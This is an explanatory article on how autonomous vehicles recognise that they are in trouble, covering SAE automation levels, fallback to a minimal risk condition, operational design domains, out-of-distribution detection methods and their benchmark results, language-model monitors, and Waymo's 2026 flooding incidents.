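# How autonomous vehicles detect that they are in trouble, and what happens when they fail to

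## What a driverless vehicle has to know about its own situation

An autonomous vehicle is a car, bus or truck that can drive itself, at least on some roads and in some conditions, without a person steering or watching. The hardware and software that drive it are called its automated driving system, or ADS. The most familiar examples of autonomous vehicles are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is the leading operator in the United States. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed in January with California's Public Utilities Commission, reports more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across four states.

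Human drivers notice many signs of trouble without trying. They ease off the pedal when the steering goes light on ice. They slow down when they see a flat brown surface where a street should have kerbs and lane markings, even before working out why. After ten minutes behind the same parked lorry, they start to wonder. Sensors alone don't let a vehicle recognise these problems, so engineers have to design a different check for each. To detect slipping wheels, software can compare how fast each wheel turns with how fast the vehicle is moving, and treat a gap between the two as lost grip. To recognise the odd-looking street, it needs a measure of how far the incoming sensor data are from its training data. For the ten-minute wait, it needs a clock and a way to tell a slow traffic light from a dead end. Such checks are called self-monitoring. The ADS uses them to look for signs in its surroundings,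 its own condition and its progress that it cannot safely go on as it is.

The usual reference for the vocabulary is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation with no limits on where it works), according to which jobs fall to the human and which to the machine. Up to Level 3, a human is still expected to sense some faults. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human supervises, so if a faulty brake makes the car pull to the left, the driver notices the drift and corrects it. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does the driving but a person must stand ready. If a tyre bursts, SAE International expects that person to feel the car lurch and steer for the shoulder,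 whether or not the system has raised an alarm. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the ADS has to recognise the pull from a faulty brake itself, correct it, and carry on in a reduced "limp-home" mode until it can stop.

The ten-minute wait fits this scheme less well. J3016 is built around the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination. A car stuck behind a parked lorry may be doing every part of the driving task correctly.

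### Stopping when nobody can take over

Every automated driving system (ADS) below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed to drive in. When the vehicle leaves those conditions, or has a fault serious enough to impair its driving, normal driving has to end, and what happens next is called the fallback.

In a car with a driver, the fallback is usually for the driver to take over. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is already supervising when this happens. At Level 3, the ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. That person may then drive on, for instance around a crash scene, so the car need not stop.

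In a driverless vehicle, the ADS has to perform the fallback by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, a Level 4 car has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Doing that reliably takes spare equipment, such as a backup power source or a second computing module, because the failure may have disabled the equipment that was driving the car. A system that drives well can still perform the fallback poorly, since the two are separate abilities.

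There is less agreement on how good the stop has to be. Under J3016, halting in the current lane can count. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an objection that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage in the circumstances, then any system that can stop at all achieves it, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. The proposed solution is to separate the stop a vehicle can attain from the stop people should expect of it. The expected stop would depend on the vehicle and the road but never on the ADS. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both the attainable stop and the expected one. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, so that the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best the vehicle can attain, but it is still a failure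 because the car was mechanically able to reach the shoulder.

This distinction seems right for judging robotaxis. Without it, a car that blocks a junction because its own software could not continue driving still meets the definition. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, goes some way towards the stricter view. A company must describe how its vehicle will come to a safe stop after an ADS failure, including how it will move out of active lanes as far as practicable.

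Regulators have otherwise adopted the SAE definitions with few changes. The companion text, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeats SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition almost word for word. The department announced both sets of rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California's older definition, which Waymo quoted in its January filing, tied the minimal risk condition to a failed system or an unresponsive human driver. The new wording covers any trip that "should not" continue, so it can also apply when the vehicle is working properly but the road conditions are bad.

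UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle-standards forum had approved the first global regulation for automated driving. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

Remote assistance differs from remote driving. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, while a remote assistant gives information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to do all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

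Most of the official texts clearly separate remote assistance from fallback. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. California allows an assistant to alert the ADS that it needs to fall back, but the ADS carries out the manoeuvre itself. The UN's wording is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to treat "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as synonyms and to note that the area is still developing.

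Under these definitions, the request for help starts with the vehicle. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes the normal sequence (AVSC, 2023). The vehicle encounters conditions it was not designed for, the ADS brings it to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can then request help. If the ADS has not detected a problem, nothing triggers a request, and even a well-staffed control room may not learn of the problem until a passenger or bystander calls.

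### Five steps, and one picture of failure

To detect that it is in trouble and act on it, a driverless vehicle has to sense the hazard, recognise what it is, judge whether it can cope, respond, and get help. If an empty robotaxi is found standing in water up to its door sills, any of these five steps could have failed.

| Step | What may have gone wrong | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the hazard | Still water reflected too little laser light back to the sensors, and nothing registered | Different or additional sensors |
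| Recognise what it is | The sensors picked up the surface, but the software classed it as wet asphalt | Training on more examples of standing water |
| Judge whether the vehicle can cope | The software identified water and put its depth too low | A better depth estimate, or a stricter limit |
| Respond | The estimate was right, but the car braked too late | New rules for braking and stopping |
| Get help | The car stopped at the edge and asked for help, and the water rose while the request waited | More staff, or a better radio link |

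The right fix depends on which row applies. More remote staff would not help the car in the first row, because it never sent them a request. A better depth estimate would not help the car in the second, because its software did not detect any water. An early failure tends to prevent the later steps from running, so an investigator who works backwards from the stationary car may stop before reaching the original failure. The industry has begun to distinguish between stops that look alike. In December 2025, AVSC (2025) published a taxonomy of the conditions in which driverless vehicles stop.

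The photograph shows a miss, a real hazard that the monitor reported too late or not at all. The car that stopped for an empty bag made the opposite error, a false alarm. Designers trade misses against false alarms. A vehicle that halts for every unfamiliar shape will rarely drive into a flood, but it will often block traffic.

### Writing the limits down and checking them on the road

An ODD begins as a written list. AVSC (2020) published a framework and a common vocabulary for writing one. An ODD can be narrow, as the examples in J3016 show. One is a truck that hauls parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads during the day. Another is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

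For a commercial service, the California DMV requires the company to state the ODD and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also list the conditions in which the vehicles cannot operate reliably, explain how it identifies weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition, and describe what the ADS does if it ends up outside the ODD. Before applying, most companies must complete 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD. When it announced the rules, the DMV noted that it can also impose its own limits, including on weather.

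Waymo's list predates these requirements and is very broad. The version California approved in November 2025 covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour of the day. It allows driverless operation in "all rain, fog, and other conditions" except when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The only tight limit is geographical, restricting operation to two mapped areas in northern and southern California. Waymo says it may narrow these limits at any time for some or all of its vehicles, for instance around certain road features or in certain weather. It also says its ADS is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if a vehicle meets conditions outside the limits.

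Each kind of limit needs its own check while the vehicle is driving, and some checks are much better than others. The map boundary is easy to check because it is stored in a database and the vehicle tracks its own position closely, so the route planner can keep to roads inside it. Operators can add road closures the same way. Once one Waymo vehicle has met an unplanned closure, the company can route the rest of its fleet around it. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can also declare an "avoidance area" that companies must direct their vehicles to leave or avoid.

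Weather feeds are coarser. Forecasts, rain radar and roadside weather stations let an operator call its cars in before a snowstorm, but a county forecast doesn't show the conditions under a particular railway bridge. For those, the vehicle has to rely on its own sensors, which can detect thickening fog, heavier rain or a loss of grip. Waymo's vehicles, for example, tend to slow down as fog or rain gets worse, though this check does not make them stop driving.

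Even with good sensors, the edge of an ODD can be unclear. SAE International notes that weather and lane markings can change within seconds, and that a passing change does not necessarily put the vehicle outside its ODD. The ADS determines when the change calls for a fallback. SAE's example is a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade briefly, the system relies on its map and the vehicle ahead; when they fade again for longer, it asks the human to take over. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the boundary partly a matter of judgement, and the system has to judge its own limits. Waymo's word "widespread" is similarly hard to apply. A single car's sensors cannot detect whether ice is widespread, and one frozen bridge on an otherwise clear night is, on a literal reading, inside the ODD.

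### A flooded street on a permitted road

Suppose the road, the hour and the rain are all permitted, but two feet of water covers the road, a hazard like the one Waymo encountered in San Antonio. Waymo's California list does not mention flooding, and the phrase "other conditions" seems to cover it. The state's examples of restricted conditions include snow, fog, black ice, wet road surfaces and construction zones, but not flooding. Companies may add to the list.

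A stricter weather limit, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain, would cancel many safe trips and still let some cars reach deep water, because flooding is a condition of the road and depends only indirectly on the weather. Water can collect after the rain has stopped or arrive from a creek upstream, while a cloudburst over a well-drained avenue may leave only spray.

A company could exclude flooded roads from its ODD, which would help settle who was at fault afterwards but would not stop the car from driving into one. To know that it had left its ODD, the vehicle would first have to sense the water and recognise it, and it might fail to do either. The exclusion is more useful when the operator also marks low crossings that often flood on the map and closes them when the forecast is bad, although this only works where flooding is expected. Rerouting the fleet after one car encounters a flood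 protects only the cars that come later.

The definitions leave a gap here. Under J3016 and the California rules that follow it, only a system failure or an exit from the ODD triggers fallback. Neither applies to a sound car on a permitted road in permitted weather, so the ADS must deal with the water as part of ordinary driving. It has to detect the water and stop, as it would for a fallen tree, and perhaps ask a remote assistant for help. J3016 allows for this, since one of its examples of remote assistance involves unannounced roadworks inside the ODD. But this depends entirely on perception, because if the software mistakes the water for road, neither fallback trigger applies.

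### Broken parts, and working parts that get it wrong

A car can drive into that water even when every component is working. Safety engineers treat this as a different problem from a breakdown and have a separate standard for each.

Breakdowns fall under functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles first published in 2011. It deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a radar or the main power supply fails. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avert it. Worse ratings bring stricter requirements, which commonly mean self-tests and spare components that take over after a failure. The backup power source and second computing module in J3016 are examples. The third factor is a problem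 for robotaxis, because a hazard in an ordinary car is rated less serious if the driver could still steer to the kerb, and a driverless car has no driver.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a car may mistake still water for wet asphalt even though its sensors meet their specification and its software runs as written. Engineers working to this standard look for the conditions that expose such weaknesses, then improve the function or restrict where and when it may run, and test it again. They also classify driving situations as safe or unsafe, and as known or unknown. A company can work through the known unsafe situations, but the unknown ones are harder because nobody can write a test for a situation nobody has thought of.

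SAE International makes much the same distinction, defining a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from performing as its designers intended. Under that definition, a weakness in the design itself is not a failure, so the flooded street sets off neither of the two fallback triggers. The California DMV asks for evidence on both malfunctions and design weaknesses. A company's safety case, its structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, must cover functional safety and the safety of the intended function, and the account of its testing may include how it deals with known and unknown unsafe situations.

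An ADS can detect broken parts much more easily than its own misreading of a scene. It can compare a part's behavior with what is expected. For example, a voltage should stay within its normal range, two wheel-speed sensors should agree, and a radar should return something on a busy street. All of these checks can pass when a car mistakes water for asphalt, because the error is in the interpretation and the ADS has no correct record of the street to compare it with. A monitor for that kind of error has to rely on indirect signs, such as a disagreement between camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or a scene unlike anything in the training data.

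## Recognising a scene the software was not trained for

An ADS interprets sensor data mostly with neural networks. These learn from examples labelled by people to identify parts of camera images and lidar scans as "road", "car", "pedestrian" and so on. Engineers call sensor data unlike those examples out-of-distribution input. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that the field has no agreed definition of how unlike the data must be. Out-of-distribution input can come from a change in overall conditions, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night. A network can also fail on a rare scene in ordinary conditions, because every training set is finite and some things hardly appear in it.

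### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A segmentation network gives every pixel one label from a fixed list. Its last layer produces a score z for each class on the list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network has only three classes: road, pavement and vegetation. For a pixel of dry asphalt, the scores might be 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, so road gets 403 out of 413.5, or 97.6%. If a grey mattress is lying in the lane, the network has no class for it. The evidence for each class is weak, and the scores might be 3, −1 and −2. The exponentials fall to about 20, 0.37 and 0.14, but road still gets 97.6%.

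Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, not their overall level. The 97.6% means only that road fits the pixel much better than pavement or vegetation does, which is also true of the mattress, even if road fits it poorly.

Confidence can even rise as inputs get stranger. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type whose output is made of straight-line pieces, almost always give high confidence far from the training data. Far enough out, the scores grow in a straight line and the gaps between them widen. Doubling the asphalt scores to 12, 4 and 2 lifts the probability of road from 97.6% to 99.96%. Pixel values have fixed limits, so a photograph of a mattress is never "far away" in the sense of the proof. For images, Hein and colleagues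 offered a training method that lowers confidence away from the data, and reported that it worked well without hurting ordinary accuracy.

### Scores for how unfamiliar an input is

Engineers have several ways to detect an object the software was not trained to recognise, such as a mattress. Each method scores how unfamiliar the input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm.

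The oldest of these scores uses the softmax output itself:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that the top probability tends to be lower for wrong answers and for out-of-distribution inputs than for correct answers. Using this probability to flag such cases needs almost no extra computation, because the network has already produced it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a baseline that was not easy to beat. The method misses the mattress above, which scores 0.024, the same as the asphalt.

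The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), by Liu and colleagues, is the usual reference. The score is

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where T is a constant, often 1. The asphalt has an energy of −6.0 and the mattress −3.0, and higher energy counts as less familiar, so this score separates them. It is as cheap as the softmax score. But it works from the same class scores, so it fails when an unfamiliar object triggers a known class strongly. If the mattress's texture produced road scores of 6, 2 and 1, its energy would match the asphalt's.

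Other detectors look one layer earlier, at the network's features, the list of numbers h from which it computes the class scores. Training images of asphalt form a cluster in this feature space, and so do images of cars and trees. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster centre μₖ, in units of the clusters' usual spread, which the matrix Σ describes:

D(x) = minₖ √[(h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)]

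If asphalt averages 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 14 lies four standard deviations out. A recent version replaces the distance with a learned probability. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, take features from DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, and fit a model of how probable each combination of feature values is for every known class. Summing over the classes, weighted by how common each one is, gives

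p(h) = Σₖ p(h | k) P(k)

and a low value marks an anomaly.

The distance itself is quick to compute, but SAFe as a whole takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 metres in that time. A second large model, which groups the scores into whole objects, takes up three-quarters of the processing time. Feature distances also produce false alarms in new places, because an unfamiliar but sound road surface lies far from the training clusters. They also miss hazards that the features don't distinguish; a network whose training never required it to tell still water from wet asphalt may put both in the same cluster.

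Ensembles approach the problem differently. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, popularised training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. On familiar inputs they should agree, because they all learned from the same examples. On unfamiliar ones, nothing in training forced them to. With M networks, a common measure of disagreement is

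H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here p̄ is the average of the networks' probabilities, and H, the entropy, is large when probability is spread over many classes. Suppose one network gives 99% to road and another gives 99% to car. Their average is 50-50, and the disagreement is about 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. If both networks gave 50-50, the disagreement would be zero, which is the right result for a blurred but familiar pixel. Five networks need roughly five times the computation of one. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running a single one several times with random parts switched off. With either method, networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and measuring disagreement won't detect it.

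Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image and rebuild it. The score is the difference between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂:

e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The network was trained to rebuild asphalt but not mattresses, so its reconstruction of the mattress should be distorted. A related method, image resynthesis, generates a new street scene from the predicted labels and compares it with the camera image. Both methods need a second network that generates whole images, which Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, describe as prohibitively demanding. A good generator may also rebuild a plain, smooth object quite well, so the comparison can miss it, while a bad one distorts ordinary leaves and causes false alarms. Reconstruction is now used mainly as a baseline, as in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring newer driving models, which uses autoencoders trained on 125,969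 images of normal driving.

### Comparing the sensors with each other

A car with several sensors can also check them against one another. If a camera network and a lidar each estimate the distance to an object, as d₁ and d₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the check is

r = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the lidar puts an object at 20 metres, give or take 0.1, and the camera network puts it at 28 metres, give or take 2, the gap is four times the expected error, so at least one of them is probably wrong. Radar adds a direct measurement of speed, which should be near zero for anything the camera software has labelled a parked van. A detailed map adds the positions of kerbs and lane lines. If the sensors don't detect a kerb where the map shows one, either the map is out of date or something is covering the kerb.

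Comparing the sensors' readings takes little computation. The expense comes from adding sensors, keeping them precisely aligned and matching their timing, since a few hundredths of a second matter at speed. Sensors can also disagree when none is faulty. Laser light passes through a shop window that the camera records as a reflection, and radar returns a strong echo from a metal drain cover that a car can safely drive over. A disagreement doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. The comparison also misses errors that all the sensors share, as when neither the camera nor the lidar distinguishes a sheet of still water from the road.

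### How well the detectors work on odd objects

Researchers usually report two numbers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The false alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal pixels the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the anomalous ones. Random scoring gives 95%.

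AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists the maximum softmax method with an AUROC of 93.1% on the Fishyscapes Static benchmark, but an average precision of only 26.8%. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and average precision summarises it across all thresholds.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a camera benchmark that researchers still use in 2026. It has two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 web photographs of 26 kinds of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, that fit none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a standard set of street images. The obstacle track contains 327 photographs of roads in Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow, with objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road. The correct labels are private, so competitors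 must send their predictions to the benchmark's server.

Most of the methods above did poorly in the first results. On the anomaly track, when set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels, maximum softmax also flagged 72.0% of normal pixels, Mahalanobis distance flagged 87.0%, and an ensemble flagged 91.1%, which is barely better than random. Image resynthesis flagged 25.9%, the lowest rate among methods that were not trained on examples of odd objects. A network trained to give uncertain outputs on such examples flagged 15.0%.

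Scores have since improved greatly. The table compares two methods from 2026, one from 2025, and UNO, a 2024 method that Delić developed with other colleagues. Like the 2021 winner, UNO is trained on added examples of odd objects. The *OoDDINO* figures come from Mu and colleagues' paper.

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms at 95% detection | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms at 95% detection |
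|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO, 2024 | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| *OoDDINO*, 2025 | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| Mu and colleagues, 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| Delić and colleagues, 2026 | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the two 2026 papers give different anomaly-track false alarm rates for the same older method, RbA (4.6% in one and 11.6% in the other). Methods that skip the special training still perform much worse. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports a precision, averaged over thresholds, of 51.3% on the benchmark's obstacle data, against 30.7% for the next comparable method.

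Even a false alarm rate of 0.04% means about 320 wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image where road fills two-fifths of the frame, and the smallest obstacles in the benchmark cover about 50. Pixel scores also favour large objects. The best method of 2021 had a false alarm rate of 0.8% on the obstacle track, but when Chan and colleagues counted whole obstacles, requiring a match of more than half, the method missed 177 of 388 and reported 158 that weren't there.

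High scores may not carry over to other streets either. Delić and colleagues also tested detectors on ISSU, a larger benchmark. UNO, which has the lowest anomaly-track false alarm rate in the table, flagged more than 90% of normal pixels on every part of ISSU when its training images came from Cityscapes. SAFe flagged far fewer, 1.7% to 4.8% for obstacles on the road and 16.9% to 20.4% for anomalies anywhere in the scene. This test is probably more useful than the original one for a company that wants to open in a new city.

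In the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, patches of drivable road that look different from the rest count as "not obstacle". This is reasonable for repaired tarmac, but it means a top score is not evidence that a detector would notice a dangerous change in the road surface.

### Odd objects in lidar data

Cameras have had road-anomaly benchmarks for years, but lidar had none like them until *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), who released what they believe is the first public road-anomaly dataset with dense 3D labels. According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the dataset contains 72 drives recorded with a 128-beam lidar, past natural debris and deliberately placed objects, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. An ensemble found only 17.7% of the odd objects in the validation drives, and Monte Carlo dropout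 found 3.5%.

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined the lidar with eight cameras. Compared with LIDO, an earlier lidar-only method, it raised average precision from 27.5% to 35.7% and cut the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 34.9% to 10.6%. It takes 46 milliseconds per scan, fast enough for a moving car. Its AUROC is 97.2%, but false alarms still far outnumber correct detections because only some 45 of the roughly 99,000 points in an average scan belong to an odd object. When the detector is set to catch 95% of those, it also flags about 10,500 normal points per scan, or roughly 250 for every correct one.

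The cameras account for less of the improvement than the headline comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues first retrained the lidar part on the dataset's own normal scans, which alone cut false alarms to 12.9%. Adding the images cut them by a further 2.3 points and produced most of the gain in average precision. It is also unclear whether their method is the best on this dataset, because their comparison omits *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which uses the same benchmark.

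Combining sensors is different from checking them against each other. In one robustness test, the system received camera images from another part of the same drive, at least 25 metres away, and its average precision fell only from 35.7% to 35.0%. This is good for a system that has to keep working with a faulty camera, but it would be useless as a consistency check, because the output barely changed even though the cameras and the lidar were recording different places.

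### An odd object may be harmless, and a familiar one dangerous

All these benchmarks score a detector on finding unfamiliar things, but a vehicle has to determine whether it can safely continue. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should therefore judge the whole system, from the sensors to the decision and its consequences, instead of one network on separate images. In their example, a delivery drone's vision network might miss an unfamiliar bird far away or a nearby tree. A score that counts errors per image treats these mistakes the same, although the first probably has no effect and the second may cause a crash.

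An inflatable dinosaur in a front garden is extremely unusual, but it almost never matters to a passing car. The software could test whether a doubtful object matters by running the route planner twice, with and without the object. If the planned path is the same both times, the car can drive on without an alarm.

A scene can also be unusual when every object in it is familiar, and this is harder to detect. A traffic cone on the verge is normal, but one in the middle of the lane may mean the lane is closed. Mu and colleagues argue that existing detectors miss such cases because they respond to unusual textures. To correct this, they made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary street objects, such as bins and cones, onto the road. The resulting detector did well on SegmentMeIfYouCan but had a false alarm rate of 11.6% on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, where the older PixOOD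 method had 0.5%. They attribute the higher rate to the detector's reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

A monitor that examines ten images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring five alarms in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but the same odd shadow stays in view from one image to the next, and the same fog may last for the whole trip. Misses cluster in the same way, and a run of them is much more dangerous than the same number spread over an afternoon. According to Sinha and colleagues, detecting harmful shifts reliably while a robot is operating is a largely open problem.

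They also point out that a robot must always do something, even when its monitor detects that the vision network is unreliable. The drone in their example might land, but landing on a busy road would create a new hazard. So engineers have to design the monitor and the fallback together.

The paper largely concedes that its argument has a practical weakness. Testing a whole vehicle in rare conditions is slow, and simulators often allow only crude changes such as turning day into night, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark of still images and compare the results. Provable guarantees are practically unattainable without restrictive assumptions. Engineers will also still need image benchmarks because planning software cannot account for the importance of an object that the perception software never reported. Still, Sinha and colleagues seem right that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that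 a vehicle is safe.

### Language models as monitors

A person can tell that traffic lights on the back of a lorry are cargo because they have general knowledge about lorries and traffic lights. Large language models acquire such knowledge from text, and Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tried to use it in *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models*. Their software turned a camera image into a written list of objects, and a language model then assessed whether anything on the list could cause trouble.

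A large language model can take seconds to reply, so *Real-time anomaly detection and reactive planning with large language models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two stages. A fast detector compares a compact numerical summary of the scene with summaries of normal experience. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model determines whether the vehicle needs a fallback and which one. In the meantime, the controller keeps to paths from which every possible fallback is still available.

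Newer systems use vision-language models, which process images directly. This avoids the errors that arise when one program describes the scene and another reasons about the description. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model from Nvidia as a monitor running alongside the driving software. The model receives five frames covering five seconds and is instructed to answer only "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown". An answer of "Anomaly" would hand control to a separate fail-safe system.

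Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds to process each frame, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 350 metres. Faster software cut the delay to 0.485 seconds, or about 7 metres of travel, on a high-end desktop graphics card. A hazard that appears between two checks cannot be detected until the next one, which adds to the delay.

The model's accuracy was poor. In practice material for the British driving theory test, it detected 51 of 66 hazards (77.3%). It also raised an alarm in 84 of 180 normal windows of footage, so only 37.8% of its alarms were correct. A compressed version was slightly faster but detected 10.6% of the hazards.

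Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 90% detection and 80% precision, and count the precision target as met because the model reached 82.8% on still photographs of damaged roads. But damage appeared in 79% of those photographs, so flagging every one would have given a precision of 79%, only 3.8 percentage points lower. On video, which is what a car would use, the model missed both targets. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

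Language can also improve a detector without a model that generates text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) matches image features to text descriptions of known classes, which helps the detector avoid flagging normal background as an anomaly. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly data, this raised average precision by 6.4 points over Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on.

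Researchers now pair fast and slow networks for driving as well as for monitoring. *DRIFT* (2026) describes two main designs. One runs a fast path with no language model beside a slow path that has one, and the other uses a single model that reasons at length only when necessary. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a large vision-language model updates its reading of the scene a few times a second. A small network combines the latest reading with the newest camera image and plans a path in 32 milliseconds, which fits within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 updates a second. This solves much of the speed problem, but the design has no monitor to raise an alarm when the slow model misreads the scene.

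Some models also write out their reasoning before they steer, so a monitor can compare that reasoning with the planned path, as *Drive the Thoughts* does. If the text gives a reason to stop but the path goes straight on, something has gone wrong. The check can't help when the text and the path share the same error, such as when the text describes a clear road and the car drives into an obstacle.

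*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of such models in robotics, notes that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may lead to the collision it was meant to prevent. That favours fast checks for anything close to the car. A slow model is better suited to hazards that develop over several seconds, such as cones gradually closing off a lane.

### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

In a December 2025 post on its website, Waymo described its own fast-and-slow design, in which one network combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets rare and complicated scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and there may be enough room to drive past, but the slower model can signal that the car should take another route.

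This shows that language-model reasoning about odd scenes has moved beyond university research, but not how well it works. The academic benchmarks don't show that either, because they score research methods on public images, while a robotaxi has its own sensors, maps and a far larger training set. To judge a company's system, an outsider would need to know how many hazards it misses, how often it raises false alarms, how long the slow model takes and what the car does in the meantime. The California DMV may learn some of this from the safety cases it now requires.

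## Floodwater: seeing it, judging its depth and stopping

Waymo has had to disclose more about flooding than outsiders usually learn. In 2026, its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta and blocked a flooded street in San Francisco. After the San Antonio incident, the company filed a safety recall, a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The recall report shows roughly where the car went wrong in the five steps from sensing a hazard to getting help.

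### Why still water is hard to sense

Dry asphalt is rough, so it scatters each lidar pulse in every direction and some of the light returns to the sensor. Still water acts more like a mirror. The pulse hits it at a shallow angle, and much of the light bounces forward, away from the car. According to the standard equations for reflection, a lidar two metres above the road loses about 30% of its light this way when the water is 10 metres ahead, and nearly 80% at 50 metres. Most of the rest enters the water, which absorbs the near-infrared light that lidars use. So little light returns that the scan has a gap where water covers the road.

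A gap in the lidar data is weak evidence of a flood, because black cars and asphalt under a thin film of rain also return little light. Software that treated every gap as deep water would keep stopping the car in wet weather.

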